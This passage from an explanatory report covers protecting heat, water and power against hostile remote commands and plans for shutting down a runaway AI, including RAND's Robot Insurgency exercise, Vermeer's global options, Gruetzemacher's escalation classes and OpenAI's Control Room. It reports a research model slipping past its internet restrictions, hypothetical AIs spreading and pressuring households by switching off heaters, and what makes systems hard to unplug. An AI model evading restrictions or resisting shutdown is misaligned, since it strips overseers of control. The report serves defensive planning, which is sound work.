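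However, resisting an AI may require far fewer people than fighting a war. Ukraine needs soldiers, taxpayers and factory workers for years, so the attitudes of millions matter. Disconnecting a computer system might take only a few technicians who have access to it and enough fuel, food and communications to do the work. Their ability to act would matter more than public morale, and a government could protect that ability in advance more easily than it could keep a whole population warm.

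## Keeping services running when the network is lost or hostile

Engineers can protect heat, water and power services by making harmful commands ineffective, or by preparing people to run the equipment without the network. Each measure protects against only some failures.

### Limits built into devices

Under regulations passed in 2021, Britain already requires that a home car charger still be able to charge a car after losing its network connection. This protects drivers if a server fails or the manufacturer goes bankrupt. To resist a hostile command, they would also need a control that the network can't override.

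Waterworks often have a manual control called a hand-off-auto switch. On "auto", a pump follows the controller, and on "hand", it runs regardless of the controller's commands. West Yost, an American engineering firm, designs water systems with switches wired directly to the equipment. It gives the example of valves that flush a well, which may stop working in an attack if they are wired only through the controller.

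Xcel's customers in Colorado had an override too, but it was software that the company could block. A home boiler could have a sturdier one, such as a mechanical thermostat that starts the burner whenever the house falls below 12°C. Nobody would be comfortable, but the cold would be much less dangerous. The thermostat would not help if a bad update had ruined the control board that lights the burner.

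Random delays protect the grid from sudden jumps in demand. The British regulations require chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their rate. If 150,000 chargers of 7 kW were all told to start at once, demand would jump by 1.05 GW without a delay, about the size of the sudden increase that triggered load shedding in the British grid model. With starts spread over ten minutes, demand would rise by less than 2 MW a second, which would give operators time to bring in more generation.

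The random delay has to run in the charger, because an intruder on the manufacturer's server could remove a delay that ran on the server. It also can't apply to every command, since services that steady the grid within seconds would be useless if they came ten minutes late. And it does little to protect households. If an AI switched off a million heaters to pressure their owners, a random delay would only make some homes start cooling a few minutes after others.

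A cap on how many devices one organisation can command at once would help households more, because it gives people time to notice an attack. If a manufacturer could switch off at most 1 per cent of its heaters an hour, an intruder would need more than four days to switch them all off. As with Britain's smart meters, a separate organisation would have to enforce the cap, and attackers would try to abuse any emergency exception.

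### Starting from the worst physical outcome

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which wrecked the generator in the Aurora test, has developed a method that assumes a skilled attacker will get into the network. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes how INL researchers spent years closing weaknesses in American energy systems and concluded that nobody could close them all. In 2016, they started looking instead for physical changes that would limit the damage from an attack, using $300,000 of the laboratory's own money.

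A team using the method first chooses the operations that must not fail and the attacks that threaten them. It then maps everything those operations depend on, works out the path an attacker would take and the information they would need, and removes or blocks the path. At one natural gas company, the team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed its focus to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection.

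INL teaches a related approach through a fictional water utility, described in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) and *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024). The utility's booster stations pump water over hills and long distances. It has few staff and no remote controls, so workers drive up to two hours to reach some stations. A grant now lets it run the pumps through a cloud service.

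An ordinary security review finds little wrong. The software company repairs flaws regularly, the cloud provider is experienced, and encryption protects the messages between the cloud and the stations. Lampe and Wright then ask what would happen if an attacker got through anyway. They expect very little loss if the attacker only turned all the pumps off, because staff could run the stations by hand. In the worst case, the attacker would misuse the controls to damage the pumps, causing an 18-month outage.

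The utility can tolerate an outage of less than a day but not the loss of equipment it needs, and pumps take longer to replace than anything else it buys. Its engineers therefore want a safeguard that depends on physics, has no network connection and is visible to a worker on site. The slides show a timer relay, a simple switch that can limit how the controller operates the pump. The relay works the same way whether a command comes from an operator, a criminal or an AI.

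The engineers also considered a networked drive that could vary the pump's speed, but left it out because the pump only needed to be on or off. A plain relay does that job and gives an intruder fewer settings to change. In their slides, they also question whether the utility should automate adding chlorine, which it is used to doing by hand. Staff who no longer visited a station might not notice an empty chlorine tank if the system reported it as full.

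If the cloud service fails or comes under attack, the utility returns to manual operation. A contract provides enough staff for two weeks, after which the utility would need emergency workers and money. Two weeks is much longer than the attacks on American waterworks in July 2026 lasted. The method protects the pumps first because two weeks is still far less than 18 months, and nobody can run a wrecked pump by hand.

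One weak point in the plan is that the utility is certain its staff will remember how to run the stations manually, yet it is buying the new system so that they can visit less often. Wright and Lampe recommend that utilities define several reduced ways of operating, including one for when staff can't trust the readings on their screens, and practise each regularly. Without that practice, the skills would probably fade within a few years.

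Most of the evidence that the method works comes from Idaho National Laboratory (INL). Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, calls the first trial, at Florida Power and Light, a success and counts more than 35 training and security projects since. He does not give figures for attacks stopped or outages shortened, which would be hard to measure. INL also reports that in Idaho, 45 per cent of those who answered an official's letters said they would include the approach in their funding proposals, though people who answer such letters are probably keener than those who don't. One specialist estimated that 80 per cent of the necessary changes are fairly simple.

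### Separate networks and spare parts

Many utilities keep the network that runs their pumps or breakers separate from their office computers and the internet. This closes the easiest way in, but a private network can be just as dangerous if every device on it can contact every other, as happened at the smaller Polish heating plant. A one-way link is safer because it lets readings out and physically can't carry anything back. It therefore works for monitoring but not for sending commands.

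Spare controllers matter when an attack has ruined the software in the originals. Bochman and Assante (2017), in *Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025*, imagined such an attack on Bangkok's waterworks. In their story, crews quickly use up their spare devices and frantically call manufacturers. After five days the taps are still dry, and some power stations have had to cut output for lack of cooling water.

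Two INL specialists wrote the story as a warning, not a forecast, but the shortage is plausible because utilities buy spares for ordinary breakdowns. A hypothetical utility with 500 controllers, of which 2 per cent fail each year, might sensibly keep ten spares. If one bad update ruined half the controllers, the utility would need 250 spares. Stocking that many would be expensive, and identical spares would have the same flaw until someone fixed it. Keeping clean copies of the control programs offline is much cheaper, and is enough when technicians can reload the old controllers.

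### Practising without the controls

Utilities rarely publish the results of their manual-operation drills, so most of the evidence comes from large exercises and real emergencies. The biggest exercise in North America is GridEx, which NERC, the continent's grid reliability organisation, holds every two years. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part in November 2023. They responded to simulated attacks without disconnecting any real customers, so GridEx tests decisions and communication better than it tests whether a crew can still work a substation by hand.

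DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a more physical test in November 2018. On Plum Island, off the coast of New York, engineers and security specialists spent a week trying to restart a dead grid while another team, acting as attackers, kept interfering. This is closer to the situation in the leverage argument than an ordinary black start is, because the opponent is still active. But the grid was small, and the participants knew in advance that they would be attacked.

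One of the better records of long manual operation comes from Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company that had about 35,000 employees when ransomware struck it in March 2019. Many of its plants switched to manual work. The division that makes shaped aluminium parts produced about half its normal output in the first days and 70 to 80 per cent a week later. A waterworks could get by for a while at half its output, with low pressure and restrictions on use, but an electricity grid with half its supply would have to cut off customers in turns.

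### Ukraine's smaller power plants

Ukraine is trying to make its electricity supply harder to destroy by spreading it over more sites. In 2024 President Zelensky set a target of up to 1 GW of new small gas-fired generation that year and another 4 GW later. Cities have installed gas engines near heating plants and water pumps so that the plants and pumps can run when the grid fails. In September 2025 the energy company DTEK opened batteries at six sites, totalling 200 MW. It said they could supply 600,000 homes for two hours, which is about a third of a kilowatt per home.

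These additions did not prevent the long outages of the following winter. Even the full 1 GW would cover well under a tenth of Ukraine's winter demand, and much of Kyiv's piped heat still comes from a few large plants. The small units are most useful for keeping hospitals, pumps and shelters running. No one can say how much worse the winter would have been without them, because there is no similar country under similar attack to compare with Ukraine.

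Spreading generation across many small plants also protects better against missiles than against hostile commands. Russia needs many more missiles to hit a hundred small plants than one large one. But if all hundred take commands from the same supplier's server, someone who breaks into that server could stop them all at once. Small plants reliably protect against remote shutdown only if their operators can run them without that server.

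### Why rooftop solar goes dark in a blackout

Most houses with solar panels lose power in a blackout, even in full sun. An ordinary solar inverter measures the alternating voltage on the grid and feeds in current in step with it. When the grid goes dead, the inverter has no voltage to match. Safety rules also require it to stop, within two seconds under the main American standard. Otherwise it could electrocute someone repairing the line, or damage equipment when the grid came back out of step with it.

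A house with solar panels needs two things to keep its power on during an outage: an inverter that can create a steady voltage without the grid, and a transfer switch that disconnects the house so that no power flows into the dead line. A battery supplies the difference when the panels produce less than the house uses, such as overnight, when a cloud passes or when a kettle goes on. A few inverters can supply one socket without a battery, but only while the sun is strong enough.

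How long a battery lasts depends mainly on whether it has to power electric heating. A 10-kilowatt-hour battery can run a fridge, some lights, an internet router and the pump of a gas boiler for about 33 hours if together they average 300 watts. The same battery would run a 2-kilowatt electric heater for five hours.

In 2022, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Will Gorman, simulated three-day outages across the United States. Solar panels with a 10 kilowatt-hour battery could meet basic needs other than heating and cooling in nearly every county and month. With heating and cooling included, the same system met 86 per cent of critical demand on average, and it performed worst where many homes had electric heating. The simulations assumed that the equipment worked as intended. In a northern European January, with short days and snow on the roof, panels would add little,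 and a house would depend on whatever charge its battery held when the power failed.

Home batteries are connected devices too. The weakness in Sungrow's online service reportedly exposed batteries as well as inverters, so an intruder could have switched off the backup along with the panels. A household that wants protection against a remote shutdown needs a system that can start and run while disconnected from the internet.

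### What households keep at home

In March 2025 the European Commission advised people to keep enough essential supplies for at least 72 hours, so that emergency services would be free to help those who can't look after themselves. Some governments ask for more, such as a week's supplies in Sweden. The Berlin outage of January 2026 lasted about 100 hours for the last customers to be reconnected, so a 72-hour supply would have run out more than a day before the outage ended.

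Many households have less than that. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reported a telephone survey of 887 New Yorkers in late 2014. Only 58 per cent had a working torch and enough drinking water and non-perishable food for three days. The figure was 70 per cent in homes where someone depended on electrical medical equipment. Only 40 per cent of these homes had registered with their utility for early warning of outages.

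Surveys can also exaggerate how well people are prepared. In 2009 the US disaster agency FEMA surveyed more than 4,000 households, and 57 per cent said they had set supplies aside for a disaster. When asked what they had, about seven in ten of those people mentioned food and about as many mentioned water, but only about two in five mentioned a torch and one in five a portable radio. Some may have owned a torch and forgotten to mention it. But nobody checked people's supplies in either survey, and some who claimed to have three days of water may not have known how much that was.

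Stored food and water would make it easier to refuse an AI's demands during the first few days. They would give much less protection against cold, which caused about two-thirds of the officially counted deaths in Texas.

### The law in December 2026

Europe's newest restrictions concern who makes the inverters and who can send them commands.

| Rule | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania's limits on remote control | May 2025 for new installations, May 2026 for existing ones | Restricts remote control of solar, wind and storage sites |
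| EU funding guidance | April 2026, with a transition until 1 November 2026 | Denies EU money to projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Makes manufacturers report weaknesses that attackers are using |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Sets security requirements for new digital products |
| Revised EU Cybersecurity Act | Proposed in January 2026, not yet law | Could allow bans on high-risk suppliers across the EU market |

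The Commission's funding guidance took effect in April 2026. *Commission blocks EU funding for Huawei solar tech* (Clark and Martuscelli, 2026) reported that a spokesperson publicly confirmed it on 4 May, citing a "risk of disruption of the EU's critical infrastructure by foreign actors". The guidance names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and also covers battery storage, according to *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters, including Chinese suppliers, extends to BESS* (ESS News, 2026). In practice it is about China, the only major supplier among the four.

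pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026) reports that projects connected to the EU grid could use the old rules if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for a decision before 1 November. Projects outside the EU with no link to its grid have until 15 April 2027. The Commission can grant exemptions, for example after delays of more than a year. It kept the November deadline despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

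The guidance restricts only EU funding, so anyone can still import and install a Chinese inverter without EU funds. Its reach is still considerable because the European Investment Bank financed about a fifth of the EU's new solar capacity in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026). The newspaper also says that owners of existing systems must gradually replace them. The Commission's published statements include no such requirement, and the law firm CMS, in *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, says that existing financing through banks and other intermediaries is generally unaffected until someone amends it.

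The revised Cybersecurity Act could go much further. The Commission told pv Europe that the act would make it possible to ban high-risk suppliers' inverters from the EU market altogether. A September 2026 draft report in the European Parliament proposed judging individual suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). The European manufacturers' association, ESMC, wants to keep the focus on countries and start phasing out their equipment without waiting for further legislation.

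Listing firms would be fairer to a company with a good security record, but regulators would have to investigate each firm, and the owner of a listed one could set up a new company. Listing countries is quicker, and it also fits the fear that a government might force any manufacturer under its authority to misuse its access. But it treats careful and careless manufacturers in a listed country alike, and leaves out careless ones elsewhere.

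Lithuania has banned remote access from China to the management systems of solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kW, pv magazine reports. Owners can keep their Chinese inverters, though the International Energy Agency notes in *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) that some have to modify existing sites to comply. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026) repeats the solar industry's call for a similar limit across the EU.

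The Cyber Resilience Act applies to digital products from any country. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell them with secure settings and no known weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The reporting duty that began in September 2026 would probably not have applied to the Sungrow case even if it had been in force, because Sungrow says it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. The act is aimed mainly at intruders, so it would do little about a manufacturer that disabled inverters through its own access, as Deye did.

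### The gap for small systems

Most of these rules affect large sites more than rooftops. *NCCS Gap Analysis* (2025), a presentation by the solar security consultancy SolarDefend, calculates that 99.2 per cent of Germany's 110 GW of solar capacity falls outside the country's rules for critical infrastructure. That is about 109 GW, or 36 times the reserve on the continental grid. The rules apply to each site separately, so they would cover a single 10 GW power station but not two million roofs with 5 kW each, even though an attacker who controlled all the roofs would command the same 10 GW.

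The United States has the same gap. According to *Supply Chain Cybersecurity Recommendations for Solar Photovoltaics*, the country's mandatory grid security standards cover only solar plants of 75 MW or more, so they exclude every home. NIST has tested five small inverters and written guidelines for households and small businesses, but the guidelines are voluntary.

EU funding limits won't close the gap either, because few homeowners pay for panels with EU money. The IEA expects the limits to miss most small rooftop systems. In October 2026 an expert group advising the Commission recommended restricting parts and software from high-risk suppliers in every part of the market, down to plug-in balcony panels, according to pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026). The Commission has not adopted this view.

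SolarDefend, a consultancy, suggests that grid companies close the gap themselves, since they decide who may connect and on what terms. They could count all the systems under one operator together and apply the rules for critical infrastructure to the total. SolarDefend sells solar security, so it would benefit from stricter rules. It lists the industry's worries too, including the cost of refitting existing systems. An inverter lasts 10 to 15 years, so rules that apply only to new ones would leave some of today's equipment in place until about 2041.

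### Cost, supply and flaws from anywhere

SolarPower Europe, which represents solar companies, first complained that the lack of written guidance was delaying projects, especially in Central and Eastern Europe, according to TaiyangNews' *SolarPower Europe Seeks Clarity On EU Inverter Funding Ban*. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, expects the restrictions to reduce new solar and storage installations in the EU by 3 per cent between 2027 and 2030, according to pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026). The consultancy forecasts a reduction of at least 5 per cent in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Energy Global's *Wood Mackenzie*. Some EU officials accept that there will be delays and higher costs but consider the alternative worse, Euronext reports.

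Avoiding a high-risk inverter supplier adds little to the total cost for most buyers. The IEA found that inverters for large solar farms cost about 75 per cent more in key EU markets than in China, but the inverter is such a small part of a solar farm that the total rises by just under 2 per cent. For a home system with a standard inverter, the total rises by 3 to 4 per cent, or $150 to $200 on a $5,000 installation. Households that want backup power would face the largest percentage increase, about 20 per cent or $1,000, because they would need a hybrid inverter, which also manages a battery.

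Estimates of Europe's inverter supply differ widely. European manufacturers say they can produce 140 GW a year against EU demand of 59 GW, according to Solarserver's *EU-Produktionskapazität für Wechselrichter übersteigt Bedarf* (2026). The IEA puts Europe's capacity at 95 GW and demand at 90 GW. The manufacturers' figure is theoretical capacity, and some of it goes to batteries or to customers abroad. By their own count, the margin is smallest for one type used in solar parks and on large commercial roofs, where demand is up to 30 GW and capacity is 36 GW, including selected makers from other Western countries. Europe could probably replace Chinese inverters overall but might run short of particular models for a few years.

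A more basic objection is that changing suppliers doesn't make the equipment secure. In PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026), Ryan Davidson, a consultant at DNV, said the policy helps Europe's energy independence but "does very little" for cybersecurity, because it does not require the protections that all such equipment needs. He added that enough Chinese inverters are already in place to cause disruption. Erika Langerova, an energy researcher in Prague, supported the policy and told PV Tech that keeping high-risk suppliers out of grid control was basic risk management. Agence Europe's *European Commission’s decision to exclude suppliers of photovoltaic panel inverters* reports that China's commerce ministry has called the policy discriminatory.

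Davidson and Langerova have different attackers in mind. Better passwords won't help if a government orders a manufacturer to switch off its inverters, but buying from a different manufacturer will. If an intruder steals an administrator's account, the manufacturer's nationality hardly matters. A hostile AI would be this kind of intruder, unless the manufacturer had given it the controls. Limits built into the device would help in both cases, as long as the attacker couldn't remove them with a software update.

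Cutting off the manufacturer would prevent such an update, but it would also block fixes for newly discovered flaws. The US communications regulator, the FCC, faced this trade-off when it blocked new models of foreign-made connected inverters on 28 July 2026. It let existing models stay on sale and keep receiving software updates until at least January 2029, according to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List*. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026) reports that less than a month later, the FCC greatly reduced the number of inverters covered. Owners who follow the German cybersecurity agency's advice to run their inverters offline face the same trade-off, and would have to reconnect them or install updates by hand whenever a serious flaw is found.

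## Plans for switching off a runaway AI, and their cost to civilians

Stopping a runaway AI by cutting its power or networks would also hurt civilians who rely on the same services. The harm would depend on how much people had to cut off, for how long, and how well they had prepared.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

British Foreign Office officials once asked Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make any kind of system hard to shut down.

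| Property | Why it makes a shutdown hard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | A flash flood |
| Imperceptibility | People notice its power, or the harm it will do, too late | A coup by trusted officers |
| Robustness | It has no single part whose failure would stop it | The internet |
| Dependence | People need what it provides | A large bank |
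| Defence | It can fight back, or deter people from trying | An army |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | An invasive plant |

Enough of any one property can protect a system. If people depend on a system enough, they may not dare to switch it off, even if the switch works perfectly. Sourbut compares this to banks that governments consider too big to fail. Shutting down such a system does a lot of damage, and everyone who would suffer has a reason to resist. He therefore asks who "we" refers to in the officials' question. A minister who wants to switch off an AI, the company that sells it and a hospital that relies on it would lose different things.

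Sourbut expected dependence to be the first of these obstacles to matter for AI, partly because people become emotionally attached to AI companions. He suggested that societies either avoid relying on powerful but unproven systems or plan how to relieve the harm of a shutdown.

Keeping AI out of essential services would not be enough to protect them, because a blackout aimed at a data centre would also cut power to nearby hospitals that used no AI.

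### A rehearsal for the US government

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to respond to a runaway AI. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The players took the roles of senior officials on the US National Security Council and had two hours to diagnose a crisis and advise the president on a response.

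The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

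During the first part, the players' recommendations depended on whom they suspected. An attack by China would be an act of war, which called for a forceful response and perhaps military moves to stop China from acting against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the best response.

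Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But players in all four groups doubted that the government could shut down dangerous equipment on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk or which to unplug first, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.

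Smith and colleagues report that the players had three priorities for preparing in advance:

- the ability to analyse an AI and a cyberattack quickly, probably with help from AI companies
- essential services that could survive an attack, with backup systems and secure communications
- a detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down

An intruder or an AI could misuse a switch that let the government remotely stop every delivery robot or water pump in an emergency. Players in two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Some suggested building physical switches into the equipment. Requiring someone to operate them on site would make them safer but much slower.

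The players also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

An exercise like this is better at showing what officials would lack than at predicting what they would do. No player risked losing heat or water by recommending a shutdown. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, largely because in RAND's story the AI had already spread so far. In the story, players also learned after a week who was responsible, which real investigators might not manage. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four groups, and current or former government officials filled the other 17.

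### Trying to stop an AI everywhere at once

If an AI had spread worldwide, the United States might consider acting alone. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, examined three ways of doing so in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). In his analysis, each looks either unlikely to work or too speculative to rely on.

The most destructive plan is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

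Even then, many of the AI's computers might survive, because buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce its strength by about 90%, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines run outdoors, so the pulse might black out whole cities without destroying the chips it was aimed at. It could also disable the computers and telephones people needed to organise a response. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut the power to those data centres or that region.

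A global internet shutdown would be less destructive but also very hard to carry out. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **Stopping the largest network operators from directing traffic.** Many of them are outside the United States, so Washington would need control over foreign companies.
- **Shutting down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies, so most lookups would fail only after about a day.
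- **Disconnecting cables and the buildings where networks meet.** This would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in the time available.

Civilians would suffer even if the shutdown only partly worked. Banks, traffic control, emergency services and industrial equipment all use the internet, and Vermeer expects massive economic damage if nobody has prepared. Homes whose boilers depend on a manufacturer's server could also lose their heating. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it, without using the internet to coordinate.

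Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs against the runaway one. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the runaway AI needed. Another type, a "hunter/killer", would look for the runaway AI and delete it.

Vermeer expects these programs to do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built them. Vermin that used up a computer's processing power could also stop its other work, such as running a waterworks. A hunter/killer would have to be independent enough to defeat the runaway AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer is unsure that both are possible. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, which would be an advantage.

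His pessimism applies only to measures that one country could take quickly and with worldwide effect. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. His paper therefore suggests that governments would have to rely on many smaller actions, planned together beforehand, but it does not show that containment is hopeless.

### Matching the shutdown to the danger

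*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a scheme for deciding how much to shut down. It distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss, in which an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accident, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people could intervene, even though none was trying to escape control.

For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes a safety limit. Breaking the connection between the systems may be enough to end an accident. An AI that resists control would adapt, so he recommends a series of increasingly severe steps against it. Leaders would have to authorise each one and keep it in place until they were confident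 the danger had passed.

| Class | Response to an AI that resists control | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, required human checks |
| 1 | Shutting down networks and computing centres | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

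A Class 0 response disrupts at most one data centre. A Class 2 response could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves it for cases in which humanity is about to lose power over its own future, and says it should require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He generally opposes triggering it automatically because a false alarm would be so harmful.

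His rule is that leaders should use a class of response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because leaders would have to estimate both kinds of damage during the crisis.

The harm would also grow with time. The blackout would have to last until people had removed the AI, because the danger could return if they restored power sooner. If removal took three days and restarting the grid then took five, the limit Great Britain has set for restoring all demand, the last customers would be without power for eight days. German waterworks with generators typically have fuel for about five days.

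Gruetzemacher suggests that people might restore the power sooner while keeping networks and consumer devices disconnected. Homes could then have light and heat again if their equipment worked offline. Equipment with this ability would therefore help people in a shutdown they had ordered themselves as well as in a hostile one.

He also wants every large power system to have a physical emergency shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer, and to require two people to prove their identities on site before the system restarts. That would make it harder for an AI to turn the power back on, but it would also slow down engineers, who already have to coordinate many sites during a black start, some of them unstaffed.

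The framework organises decisions, and nobody has tried it in a real incident. Gruetzemacher says that it leaves out how to detect and confirm a loss of control, and that the boundaries between his classes are unclear. He drew on Vermeer's work and reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, so their views of the problem are not entirely independent.

### Stopping one company's models

In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI introduced a working example of Gruetzemacher's mildest class, a system that can stop its research models without cutting anyone's power. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's wider approach, which includes keeping models in closed test environments and closely monitoring the models that staff use.

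*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a research job. Each job has its own identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If staff or a monitoring system stops the job, Control Room refuses its later requests, so the stop does not depend on the job's own program obeying an instruction. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests, so a fault stops the research instead of leaving it unsupervised.

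An incident that September showed that a fast switch is not enough. A research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room now needs 35 seconds, but a faster switch would not remove the confusion that caused part of the delay.

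Stopping a research job barely affects the public, since no hospital or waterworks depends on it. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research computers. Raj reports that the company has separate tools for taking down the models it offers to customers, and using those tools would also stop any service that relied on the models. Neither Control Room nor these tools could stop another company's AI, or a model that people had downloaded and were running themselves. Control Room is therefore most useful early on, while the AI is still on its developer's computers and few people need it.

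### Whether leaders would order a larger shutdown

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they knew that people could survive it. He prioritizes food and medicine supplies and backup power, and notes that cold countries could be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter. He also thinks these preparations could deter an AI by giving it more reason to believe that people would carry out a threat to shut it down.

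A simple calculation shows why the cost of a shutdown matters so much. Let L be the number of deaths the AI would cause and C the number a shutdown would cause. Let p be the chance that the danger is real and that the shutdown would prevent it. If leaders want to minimise expected deaths, they should order the shutdown when:

p × L > C

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would kill 100 million people and the shutdown 1 million. Leaders should shut it down if p, the chance that the AI would cause those deaths, is above 1 per cent. If better preparation cut the deaths from a shutdown to 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent. Leaders who put p at 0.5 per cent would therefore order the shutdown only if their country were better prepared.

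But if the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent, 199 out of 200 such shutdowns would kill people without preventing one. Even a decision that was right given the odds would almost always look like a terrible mistake afterwards, and few politicians would want to defend it. Preparation also makes it easier to order a shutdown by mistake, which increases the need for reliable ways to tell whether the danger is real.

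In MIRI's essay on handing control to AI, Duncan Sabien calls a quick, coordinated response to an advanced AI "realistically impossible". He accepts that people could physically switch off servers and power grids, but doubts that they could agree on a mass shutdown. He says they would have to believe in the same threat and act together, and there is no group of experts whom leaders in America, Europe, Russia and China would all trust. Opponents could call the danger exaggerated or an excuse to take away people's freedom.

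Sabien's historical example is a proposed tribute to Thomas Edison after his death in 1931. The US government considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost production and put lives at risk. President Herbert Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Sabien points out that even a two-minute blackout was too much to ask, although it needed no agreement with other countries and no belief in a hidden danger.

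The example is weaker than he suggests, because a tribute to an inventor gave people very little reason to accept any risk. In spring 2020, governments around the world closed schools and businesses to slow Covid-19, despite enormous cost and fierce disagreement. They did not all act at the same time, though, and similar differences in timing could be a serious weakness against an AI running in many countries.

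Governments do not always need public agreement during a crisis. When the Texas grid operator cut off homes in the 2021 freeze, it already had the authority and a procedure for doing so. If lawmakers decided in advance who could shut down an AI and under what conditions, officials could act without first winning public support. But such a law would work only within one country. The Texas operator also had a clear sign of danger in the falling grid frequency, and no instrument shows as clearly whether an AI is out of control.

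The RAND exercise gives some support to both sides. In the first part, when players did not know who was responsible, they wanted incompatible things, as Sabien would expect. Once they learned that an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. The players suggested setting up a private channel with China before any crisis. People may therefore be able to agree once they all believe the threat is real, but convincing them in time may be harder.

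Food stores, backup generators and manual controls would save lives in a shutdown. They would answer the part of Sabien's argument that concerns harm to civilians, and weaken the objection that a shutdown would do more harm than the AI. They would not convince a sceptical public that an AI was dangerous, or make another government switch off its data centres. The harm from a shutdown could also rise again if people came to depend more on AI, as Sabien expects.

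Governments can begin preparing without believing in a hostile AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that ordinary AI accidents will become a regular consequence of using the technology, because complicated and closely connected systems fail in ways that nobody can foresee. A country that adopted advanced AI later but lost less to such accidents could end up better off than the country that adopted it first. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, but a waterworks that can run without its network is useful in any breakdown, even if no AI ever has to be shut down.

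Gruetzemacher argues for his claim about leaders but gives no evidence of how leaders behave. RAND may be able to test it. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again, possibly with a version in which the country has invested in protecting its essential services. If players in that version ordered larger or earlier shutdowns, that would be some evidence for his claim, although the players would not have to live through the shutdowns they ordered.
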